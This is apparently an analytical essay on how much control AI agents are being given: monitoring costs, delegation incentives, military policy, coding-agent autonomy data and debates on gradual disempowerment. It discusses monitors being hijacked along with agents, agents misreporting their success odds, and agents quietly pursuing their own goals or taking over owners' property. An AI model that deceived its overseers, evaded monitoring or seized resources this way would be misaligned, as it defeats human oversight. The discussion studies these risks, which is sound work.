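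A firm could also have a second AI system monitor the agent. Shavit and colleagues estimate that using the same model for both may double the computing bill, or more than double it if the monitor reasons at length about every action. A smaller monitor costs less but may miss misbehaviour by a more capable agent. A malicious instruction that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor that reads it. Shavit and colleagues expect companies in competitive markets to feel pressure to cut monitoring to undercut one another on price. Still, doubling the computing bill could be much cheaper than paying 84 reviewers. Automated monitoring may therefore be the most practical supervision for many firms, although it means that an AI system approves the work as well as doing it.

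### A rule for delegating

The incentives and costs can go into one simple rule. Let *B* be what a principal gains by delegating a decision instead of keeping it, *p* the probability that the agent fails badly, and *L* the principal's own loss if it does. A principal that cares only about its own average result delegates when

*B* > *p* × *L*

For example, if *B* = 10, *p* = 1% and *L* = 500, the principal's expected loss is 5, so it delegates and comes out 5 ahead on average. If outsiders would lose a further 1,500 from the same failure, the total expected loss is 1% of 2,000, or 20, and society is worse off by 10 on average. The principal still delegates, because it doesn't bear the outsiders' losses. It would delegate at any failure rate below 2%, whereas society gains only if the rate is below 0.5%.

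Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, derives a general version of this point. According to a standard theorem in economics, competitive markets under ideal conditions leave no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Perrier extends the theorem to economies in which AI systems act for people but may pursue something other than those people's welfare. The result still holds, but only if someone prices or governs both the costs of that divergence and the harms to third parties. The outsiders' 1,500 violates this condition. The theorem doesn't establish how often real markets would meet it.

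Perrier also works out what happens when agents delegate to further agents. The last agent's divergence from the original principal is the sum of the divergences at each step. If a firm wants cheap and reliable parts, its agent looks only for cheap parts, and a sub-agent looks only for the quickest sale, the firm may end up with something quite far from what it wanted. (Divergences in opposite directions could also cancel out.)

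The rule assumes that the principal knows *p*, but much of the principal's information may come from the agent. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that can misreport its own chance of success. In one version, a user who does a task alone gains 0.50. A user who delegates pays 0.10 and receives 1.00 if the agent succeeds, so delegating is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 60%. The agent earns 0.10 whenever the user delegates, even if it fails, so an agent with a 50% chance of success has a reason to claim 80%. A user who believed this claim would expect to gain 0.70 but would actually gain 0.40 on average, less than the 0.50 from doing the task alone. The model's users are harder to fool because they weigh each claim against the likelihood that the agent is dishonest, but this could also lead them to turn down honest agents.

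### A race between two firms

Competition can lead a firm to delegate to agents even when it would prefer that no firm did. The payoffs below are again illustrative, with firm A's listed first.

| | Firm B holds back | Firm B delegates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm A holds back** | 6, 6 | 2, 9 |
| **Firm A delegates** | 9, 2 | 4, 4 |

Two rival firms, A and B, each choose whether to delegate control to AI agents. If B holds back, A gets 9 by delegating and 6 by holding back. If B delegates, A gets 4 by delegating and 2 by holding back. A does better by delegating either way, and so does B. Both therefore delegate and get 4 each, although they would each get 6 if both held back. A firm that delegates alone takes customers from its rival. When both delegate, neither takes customers from the other, but both still run the risk that their agents fail.

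Shavit and colleagues give the example of software companies using agents that write code quickly but occasionally introduce serious security flaws. A company that thinks its competitor is using these agents unsupervised may feel forced to do the same, and every company's software then becomes vulnerable, even if each would have preferred to go slower. Companies in this kind of race are particularly likely to adopt agents that succeed on average but fail in rare, important cases, because they can easily miss or ignore the failures.

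The race is a trap only with certain payoffs. If agents were so productive that each firm got 8 when both delegated, the firms would be right to delegate. Firms that deal with each other for years might also learn not to delegate, though each new competitor would make that harder. And the table leaves out customers, who may gain from lower prices or lose from leaked data.

### Delegating in order to commit

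All these reasons assume that the agent does the work cheaply or well. Game theory gives a reason to appoint an agent even if it is no better than its principal. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed negotiators who gain by limiting their own options, for instance by sending an agent with instructions that the agent can't change. A house buyer who can't be reached, and whose agent is authorised to pay at most £300,000, may get a better price than one who negotiates in person, because the seller can't persuade anyone to raise the limit.

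In 1987 the economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd applied this idea to competing firms whose owners choose what to reward their managers for. Suppose, as in the kind of market they studied, that two firms make the same product at £40 a unit and each chooses how many to make. The price is £100 minus £1 for every unit the two firms sell between them. An owner can appoint an agent with public, fixed orders to act as though a unit cost only £28. This agent makes more units than the owner would, and the rival, seeing this, makes fewer.

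| Who appoints such an agent | Units made | Price | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither firm | 20 each | £60 | £400 each |
| One firm | 28, against the rival's 16 | £56 | £448, against the rival's £256 |
| Both firms | 24 each | £52 | £288 each |

Each owner does better by appointing an agent, whatever the other does, but when both appoint one, both end up poorer, as in the race. This time no agent has failed, and customers benefit from the lower price. Fershtman and Judd found that the incentive reverses when firms compete by setting prices, so owners want agents that keep prices high, and customers lose.

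The strategy works only if the rival can see the orders and believes that the owner won't secretly change them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, because they can carry out actions that depend on complicated conditions. A rival might be able to inspect a program's instructions, but it can't inspect a manager's intentions. But written instructions don't determine how a neural network will behave, so an AI agent may be less credible than a simple program that does exactly what its code specifies.

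Commitment can help people cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants cooperated more when they let constrained autonomous agents play for them. Some of these experiments used public goods games, where each player decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. According to the review, people who had delegated couldn't change course during the game, so they had less chance to react emotionally to what others did. But an agent that can make promises believable can also make threats believable, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to commit "dual-use".

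A firm that delegates to save time would like to be able to overrule its agent, but one that delegates to commit itself to a course of action has to give up that power, or at least convince its rivals that it has. It would therefore choose to put resources where it can't readily take them back, which is the most extreme degree of delegation.

### Military incentives

Armed forces have the strongest reasons to delegate for speed, since a defence that waits for a person to decide may be too slow to stop an automated attack. They also fear that a rival might delegate first. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on lethal autonomous weapons mentions rivals' decisions to build such weapons as a possible reason for the United States to build them. Governments in this position face the same pressure as the two competing firms, but losing could do a country much more harm than losing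 customers does to a firm.

US policy in 2026 has put great weight on speed. In a January strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026), also known as the Department of Defense, described military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". In terms of the delegation rule, this judges that *B* exceeds *p* × *L*, but the memorandum doesn't estimate any of the three. It says vendors should get their newest models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and it lets a board that meets monthly waive requirements that aren't in statute. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting as "operational risks".

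One project in the memorandum, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. "Decision support" could mean the agents only advise, but "execution" suggests they might act. The memorandum doesn't specify which steps a person must approve.

In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) attributes the decision to an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technological change. Two months later, the leaders of the project behind the command issued near-term deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The new command suggests that the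 US military wants to move toward autonomous warfare, but it doesn't show how much authority any weapon has.

Official policy still requires a human role. The Department of War's Directive 3000.09 has covered autonomy in weapons since 2012. The department's summary of the 2023 version says that designs must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered faster adoption of military AI and an update of the directive within 90 days. It also required AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action, and held commanders accountable for using them lawfully.

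The same month, a Senate committee endorsed a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgement requirement into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the draft doesn't specify what that judgement would look like. This matters because an officer who approves each shot and one who approves a set of targets every morning could both claim to exercise an appropriate level of judgement, though the second has delegated far more. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon.

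Other governments use similarly flexible phrases. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes "appropriate human oversight" from British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" from NATO's. It also reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. All these standards keep a person responsible, but none specifies how many decisions that person must make.

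### What holds delegation back

The most general restraint on delegation is the distrust of unverified agents that Grace describes. Under the delegation rule, uncertainty about *p* can be enough to stop a cautious firm from delegating. Suppose a firm thinks that an agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5%. The average is 2.55%, so with *L* = 500 the expected loss is 12.75, which is more than the benefit of 10. If someone could prove that the true rate was 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to 0.5 and the firm would delegate. Better verification would therefore lead people to give agents more control.

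Grace expects trust to matter most where agents aren't much better than people with tools. When an agent's advantage is large, its owner may accept the risk. People can also come to trust an agent too soon. An agent that fails badly in 1% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a bad failure, so a firm could see no bad failures and conclude that the agent is safer than it is.

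*Legal liability* makes a principal pay for harm to others. If the firm in the first illustration had to compensate outsiders for their full loss of 1,500, its expected loss would rise from 5 to 20 and it would stop delegating. If it had to pay a third of their loss, its expected loss would be 1% of (500 + 500), or 10, and it would break even. So liability outweighs the incentive to delegate in this example once victims recover more than a third of what they lost. To do that, they must find out what happened, identify whose agent did it and win their case.

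Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. But the parties involved can blame one another. When the cheesecake assistant buys a ticket to Japan, the developer could have trained it better, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have withheld the authority to buy, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues suggest giving agents identifiers that can be traced to an accountable user, though criminals would have strong reasons to forge them.

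A firm also can't pay more in damages than it has. A firm with assets of 600 can lose at most 600, so its expected loss is 6 however much harm its agent might do, and it delegates to gain the benefit of 10. Compulsory insurance could close this gap, and Shavit and colleagues mention proposals that combine it with legal personhood for agents. If the policy had to cover the full 2,000, a fair premium would be at least 20, and the firm would have no reason to pay that for a benefit of 10. Insurers could also demand spending limits or human approval in return for a lower price. Voluntary insurance against the firm's own losses may instead persuade a cautious firm to delegate, because it replaces a small chance of losing 500 with a premium of perhaps 6. Insurance discourages delegation only when it covers harm to outsiders and the insurer prices the risk reasonably well.

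Platforms can block agents altogether. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, ask whether people may have an agent do what they are allowed to do themselves in an online account. A shopping site might refuse because agents overload its servers, expose other people's data or make fraud harder to spot, or because they ignore its advertisements. In Zhang and Xu's economic model, a platform free to block agents can wait until users and agent companies have spent money adapting to its site, then threaten to shut them out unless it gets a share of the gains. Users and agent companies foresee this and invest less.

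Giving users an unconditional right to delegate creates another problem in the model. Agent companies spend too little on safety because they don't bear all the harm their agents do to the platform and third parties. Zhang and Xu propose *certified delegation*, which would protect access for agents that act with the user's explicit permission, keep auditable records, respect traffic limits and meet other safety requirements. The platform could refuse all other agents. Simulations show smaller losses under this arrangement than under either extreme, though Zhang and Xu call the numbers illustrative.

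A platform can stop people from using agents, even when they have reason to, if the resource is available only through that platform. It can do little about the agents a company uses in its own warehouses and accounts. A platform could also block outside agents and offer its own, in which case agents would still direct the spending.

AI suppliers have a similar veto. Anthropic resisted the use of its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. The US government has set out to remove such vetoes. The Department of War ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms in its AI service contracts. The White House directed agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act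 against its policies, with limited exceptions. A supplier can restrain a customer this powerful only if its product is much better than the alternatives or its competitors also refuse.

*Regulation* can change the payoffs for every competitor at once, which a single cautious firm can't do. In the two-firm race, a fine of more than 3 for delegating without safeguards would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did. After the fine, a firm that delegated alone would get less than 6, and one that delegated alongside its rival would get less than 2. If the regulator caught only one offender in five, the fine would have to exceed 15 to have the same average effect.

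Regulation of this kind is weakest between countries, because firms can move abroad and no authority can fine a government. Two militaries could agree to require human approval for each strike, but each would want proof that the other was complying. A weapon that waits for approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the approval step overnight.

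## How much control agents have been given so far

Most of the evidence about how much control people give agents comes from software development, and much of it comes from companies that sell agents. There is less evidence about purchases, trading and weapons.

### How closely people watch coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude, the company's AI model. Many took place in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Anthropic timed how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted more than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That cutoff then fell somewhat, perhaps because many new users had joined. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic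 thinks it came partly from users trusting Claude more and giving it more ambitious tasks.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can switch to automatic approval, which moves the agent one step up the scale of delegation, from acting after approval to acting within limits. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%. Anthropic concludes that they had replaced approving each step with active monitoring. That is plausible, though an interruption shows only that the user was watching at that moment. The comparison may also exaggerate how much individuals change, since people who distrust an agent may stop using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

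Claude also limited its own freedom by stopping to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic's staff intervened 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic studied how other companies use agents by sampling 998,481 actions that customers' software had taken through its models. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex.

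Claude made these classifications itself, and Anthropic couldn't see what happened next in a customer's systems, so some actions may have been simulations or gone to a human reviewer later. Each action also counts equally in the percentages, whether it reads a file or transfers a million pounds.

### Research at AI companies

Agents are used most heavily inside the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Before June, agents' total running time had been less than the human total. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. These figures measure running time, and an agent can run for eight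 hours without producing anything useful.

How often agents finish a job without help is a better guide to how far researchers can leave them alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up from November, estimates that in October agents completed without human help 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

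The 46% is also a share of only the tasks that researchers delegated to agents. If researchers delegated half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, agents would be finishing 23% of all tasks of that length unaided.

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Agents use a lot of computing power, but people still decide what most of it is for. OpenAI says that people set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what its agents wrote was high-level planning. On the scale of delegation, these agents mostly act within limits.

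Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers AI's part in research, the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. To estimate how much of its research AI leads, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into several hundred types. Claude then investigated how staff did each type of work, and a separate copy of Claude graded how automated it was. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, weighted by the human time it would take, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude could be too generous or too harsh as a grader, but a consistent bias would not easily explain such a steep rise.

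The same release shows that little of this activity reaches a human overseer outside the team doing the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automated monitor checked actions before they happened and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system examined finished work and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, went to a human reviewer. Anthropic's engineers also supervise the agents they use, so people read more than those 50 transcripts. In one case, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

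### When approval becomes a formality

An engineer who gets one *pull request* (a proposed change to the code) a day can examine it properly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened when pull requests multiplied at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests that each engineer got accepted, and the company gave them AI coding tools with no spending limit. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

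By April 2026 the company had roughly reached its target, and AI was writing about 90% of the changes. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
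| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

By the end, about four in five changes went through without a written comment from a human reviewer. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, and the developer who submitted it may have checked it too. The share of changes that the company later reversed and the number of later fixes both stayed flat. That is reassuring, although reviewers who read less may also notice fewer faults.

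Officially, these coding agents still acted only after approval, but in practice many acted within limits, with software doing most of the checking. They gained this authority because of a productivity target and a shortage of reviewers, without any manager having to decide to give it to them.

The company was unusually keen on AI, but others report similar pressure. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Most of the reviewers surveyed for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said that AI had increased the number of pull requests they faced, and complained about low-effort submissions from newcomers.

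### Purchases, advertising and trading

Agents can now also spend money for people, for example by making bookings or purchases through a user's online accounts. Zhang and Xu envision giving such agents permission that the user can withdraw at any time.

Payment systems let users delegate purchases to different degrees. When OpenAI introduced shopping inside ChatGPT in September 2025, the user confirmed each order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard announced the same month, also lets a user sign an instruction in advance. For example, a user can authorize an agent to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale if they cost less than a set price. The standard makes such purchases possible, but there seems to be no reliable public total of what agents spend this way. Figures for sales that AI "influenced" don't provide one, because they can include products that AI recommended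 and a person chose to buy.

Trading by agents is similarly hard to measure. Anthropic's sample of actions included a group in which agents traded cryptocurrency for profit. The group's autonomy score, 7.7 out of 10, was among the highest, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of the trades were real. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all the actions in the sample, and no other field, including finance and e-commerce, accounted for more than a few percent.

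Older automation directs far more money than AI agents do. Trading programs have placed orders without human approval for decades. In 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The loss nearly destroyed the company, even though the software had no plan or goal of its own and was only following its rules.

Online advertising works in a similar way. When a web page loads, programs bid for its ad space in a fraction of a second. The advertiser sets a budget and perhaps a target, such as the most sales for the money, and software chooses each bid. A program that applies a fixed formula to each auction isn't an agent in the sense used here, but one that spreads a budget over a month, tries out different advertisements and moves money towards those that sell comes much closer. Credit scores and video recommendations usually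 come from tool AI rather than agents.

Military systems also vary in how much they do without human approval. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles without a person approving each shot. In Ukraine, some drones home in on a target by themselves after an operator has picked it, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. Other military software recommends targets and leaves the decision to an officer. None of these systems needs an agent that plans over many steps, and armed forces publish too little to show how many such agents they use.

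| System | What it does | Nearest level of delegation | Agent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit score | Predicts whether a borrower will repay | Recommends | No |
| Claude Code on default settings | Proposes each action and waits | Acts after approval | Yes |
| Claude Code with automatic approval | Edits and runs code until it finishes or the user stops it | Acts within limits | Yes |
| Shopping agent with a signed instruction | Buys if the price is low enough | Acts within limits | Yes, if it plans the purchase |
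| Advertising system with a monthly budget | Moves money between advertisements | Acts within limits | Arguably |
| Fixed-rule trading program | Places orders | Acts within limits | No |
| Phalanx gun | Fires at incoming missiles while switched to automatic | Acts within limits | No |

None of these systems sets its own overall budget or holds resources that people can't easily take back. The table also shows that a system can be given a lot of control without being an agent. People gave simple programs control of money and guns long before agents existed, usually for narrow jobs whose limits they could specify in advance. Agents let people delegate less predictable work.

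### Whether agents hold a majority yet

Nobody appears to have measured what share of AI-directed resources agents control. The data on AI research are unusually good, but even there, *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. To measure the share across the whole economy, a researcher would also have to find out who or what really decided each use of money and classify the software involved.

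Agents probably do not yet control most of the money that AI directs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers used an average of $856 worth of Claude Code each in April 2026. If ten million developers worldwide used agents that heavily all year, it would cost about $103 billion. Advertisers spend several times as much online each year, and older automated systems place most of it. Lending and share trading would add to the older systems' total.

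This comparison is rough because the price of running an agent doesn't measure the value of what it directs. A coding agent that costs $50 could choose the design of a payment system that handles millions, while one that costs $5,000 might produce code that nobody uses. The result depends even more on which systems count as agents. If advertising platforms that shift budgets on their own count, agents already direct a large share of the money that AI directs, and conceivably most of it. But these platforms have narrow goals and advertisers can switch them off, so a majority made up mainly of such systems would be little cause for alarm.

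### The slow-diffusion objection

Some researchers expect agents to take control of resources slowly even if the technology improves fast. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. Their view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to earlier transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet.

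Kapoor and colleagues give slow clinical trials as one example of a bottleneck, but they don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent. They ask whether institutions could make trials faster.

They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. This is a reason not to generalise from coding, where tests can often show whether a program works. Many decisions about resources are more like the research, since a company can't run a test beforehand to find out whether it should open a factory in Poland.

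Even in software, more activity doesn't guarantee more useful products. He and colleagues counted pull requests and caution that none of their checks measured how much the added code accomplishes. The company's spending on Claude Code per pull request also rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

The company took ten months to reach its target, despite unlimited AI tools and pressure from its leaders. Developers who started using AI produced about 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only about 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Many banks and governments rely on software that is much older still.

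Anthropic's figures also fit the objection. In its February study, Claude's longest stretches of work lasted about 42 minutes. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The first figure is how long the agent runs and the second is how long a person would need, but Anthropic still concludes from the comparison that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle.

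These findings give some reason to expect that AI will be slow to direct a large share of the economy. They give less reason to doubt that agents will control most of the resources AI does direct. If agents write most of a company's code, they control much of the computing power and staff time that goes into it, even if the company releases few additional products.

The main reply is that adoption has been very fast where agents work well. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes written by AI rose from near zero to about 90% over the study period. At Anthropic, the share of work that Claude led rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Outside these two firms, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, according to a later Anthropic study of Claude Code.

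Bottlenecks that might slow the spread of agents can also encourage organisations to delegate more work to them. When human review couldn't keep up, the company that He and colleagues studied moved much of it to AI within months. Other organisations could do the same, except where the law or the physical world prevents it. For example, a hospital can't replace a clinical trial with an AI reviewer unless the regulator agrees.

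Faster AI research could also shorten the wait for agents that can do open-ended work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on access to the company's internal information, measured improvement on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check this judgement. The tasks were also of the kind that AI already does best.

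The reply is therefore strongest for digital work that people can easily check and undo. On present evidence, agents could direct most of the resources in software development within a few years, while people still make most of the large investment decisions elsewhere.

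## Whether owners would keep real control

When an agent spends a company's money, the money still belongs to the shareholders, who can in principle switch the agent off and keep whatever it earned. If owners could always do that, agents might direct most resources without people losing anything important.

### Three tests of control

Legal ownership is a title that courts will enforce, and formal authority is the recognised right to give an order or sign a document. Effective control is harder to observe, because an owner who likes how things are going has no reason to use it. One way to check for it is to ask whether an owner who wanted something else could get it. The owner would have to notice the problem, have an alternative, and be able to put it into effect.

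An executive who approves everything an agent proposes may still have effective control, since a good agent would mostly propose things the executive likes. The company could find out more by slipping in 20 proposals that it knows to be bad. An executive who rejects 18 of them has effective control, while one who approves all 20 has only formal authority.

The owners of an investment fund may still control what matters to them even if they can't follow any of its trades. If the agent that runs the fund pays out whenever they ask, they decide what the money buys, though not how it is invested. Perrier's model of delegation also separates who chooses from whose welfare counts. The owners' control would be much weaker if they couldn't check the fund's reported value or needed the agent's consent to withdraw money.

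The third test is the British monarch's control over taxes. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raised it in an online exchange about the researcher Tom Davidson's critical response, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from the customs collectors of the 13th century. Early monarchs had a large say in the taxes and could spend the revenue. The office still bears the King's title, but he now has almost no say in the taxes.

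| Case | Legal owner | Formal authority | Effective control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive who approves every proposal | Shareholders | The executive | The agent, if the executive would approve bad proposals too |
| Fund whose owners can't follow its trades | Investors | The fund's managers | The agent over the trades; the investors over the proceeds, if they can withdraw |
| Monarch in whose name officials collect taxes | The state | The monarch, in name | Parliament and the government |

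Another participant in the exchange objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up the rest of their power partly because they knew this history. On that reading, the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries and surrender in others, rather than a gradual loss of control. Although the monarchy is good evidence that a title can outlast control by centuries, it is weak evidence that control is lost without a fight.

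### Whether intelligence brings power

Grace doubts that agents would gain much power just by being cleverer than people, and compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from what other people have discovered, built and organised. A person's access to all this depends on things like their job, their rights and whether anyone listens to them. An agent's access would also depend on such things, and people might choose not to give it much.

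Grace argues that agents probably wouldn't earn wages either, because they don't need pay to do the work that developers trained them for. The proceeds would go to the owners. An agent's main chance to gain influence would be to quietly serve its own goals through its work. For example, an agent that writes advertisements might word them to slightly advance those goals too.

Intelligence also seems to bring people only modest rewards. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Money, allies and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and Grace knows of no reason why intelligence should eventually outweigh a large disadvantage in all of these. People may be too alike in ability for such comparisons to reveal much. Grace answers that, at least in chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000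 rating points apart, a gap comparable to that between an amateur and someone who moves at random.

The comparison between species is less reassuring. Elephants don't rule gnats, as Grace points out, but people have far more control over elephants than elephants have over people. Grace attributes this to people sharing knowledge and coordinating, and guesses that AI systems would do both better. So the objection depends mainly on what people would let agents do. That was mostly speculation when Grace wrote in 2022, but companies have since given agents access to their code, and payment systems let agents buy things without asking each time.

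Some tasks also leave little room to outdo people. No machine can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, forks are already nearly as good as they can be, and chaotic weather limits any forecaster. In a lawsuit, a brilliant AI prosecutor might face an equally brilliant AI defender, with much the same results as before. But this balance protects only people whose agents are as good as their opponents'. Investment and business strategy are also contests between opponents, and a small advantage can compound for years. Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement overall.

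Grace also describes how these restraints could fail. Agents with no property, votes or pay might still be very persuasive, and might convince people to hand them power by claiming to be an oppressed minority.

### Davidson's case for owners

Davidson accepts that AI may make human labour worthless. People would earn no wages, but some would still own capital, which AI could invest for them. He doesn't see why competition would push agents towards owning capital themselves. A person can compete by telling an agent to make as much money as possible, never checking on it, and keeping the profit.

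Even if agents did earn wages, Davidson thinks competition could drive their pay down to about the cost of the computing power they run on, because developers can copy agents cheaply. If an agent's computing costs £1 an hour and it charges £1.20, other agents will offer to do the work for £1.10, and so on until prices leave them almost nothing to save. Governments could also tax any remaining income at more than 50%. Davidson expects these changes to concentrate wealth among a small number of people, but he doesn't expect humanity as a whole to lose control.

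One reply was that this argument would also show that companies can never grow, since competition should push their revenue down to their costs. But some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size. Davidson conceded that agents' wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, but thought they might come close.

Kulveit took Davidson's defence to be roughly that everyone would own index funds, which buy a small piece of many companies, and that the state would tax AI. He replied that index funds may not keep up with an economy that new technology is transforming. Property rights and taxes depend on the state, so people without wages would rely on it more. People may also have little say over income collected in their name, just as the King has little say over taxes collected in his.

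Davidson answered that people's agents would pick investments for them, as venture capitalists do for clients today, so they wouldn't have to rely on index funds. He thought this would fail only if the agents were quite badly misaligned. He added that property already depends completely on the state, so he didn't see why the state would matter more to people who live on capital.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, explained why people without wages would depend more on the state to protect their property. A household that earns £30,000 in wages and £10,000 from investments would lose a quarter of its income if someone stole the investments. A household with the same investments and no wages would lose all of its income. The state protects both households' property in the same way, but the second would be much worse off if that protection failed.

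Duvenaud also argued that most people in the United States and Canada had, at the time, no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advice. A participant in the exchange replied that the same laws would also keep most agents out. Duvenaud thought that the few agents with inside access could copy themselves quickly to exploit it, and the participant asked why people with the same access and their own agents couldn't do just as well. The participant's objection seems right, because such restrictions would favour well-connected people over everyone else but give agents no obvious advantage over those people.

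Another co-author, David Krueger, argued that owners might knowingly give up control. An owner could accept a bargain to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over everything they own and does as it pleases. Those who took this bargain could compete harder in the meantime, which would pressure everyone else to take it. The owners might all gain by agreeing to refuse, but they would first have to agree on how to divide the gains, which has no clearly correct answer.

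Davidson thought this story required misaligned AI, because otherwise the owner could hand over to an AI that kept serving the owner's interests. Krueger disagreed because he thought the hard choice between short-term and long-term goals was enough. But his main worry was that safe agents might perform much worse than unsafe ones. Owners who knew how to build agents that serve them might then still use unsafe ones, because their competitors do.

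### Who controls an institution's agents

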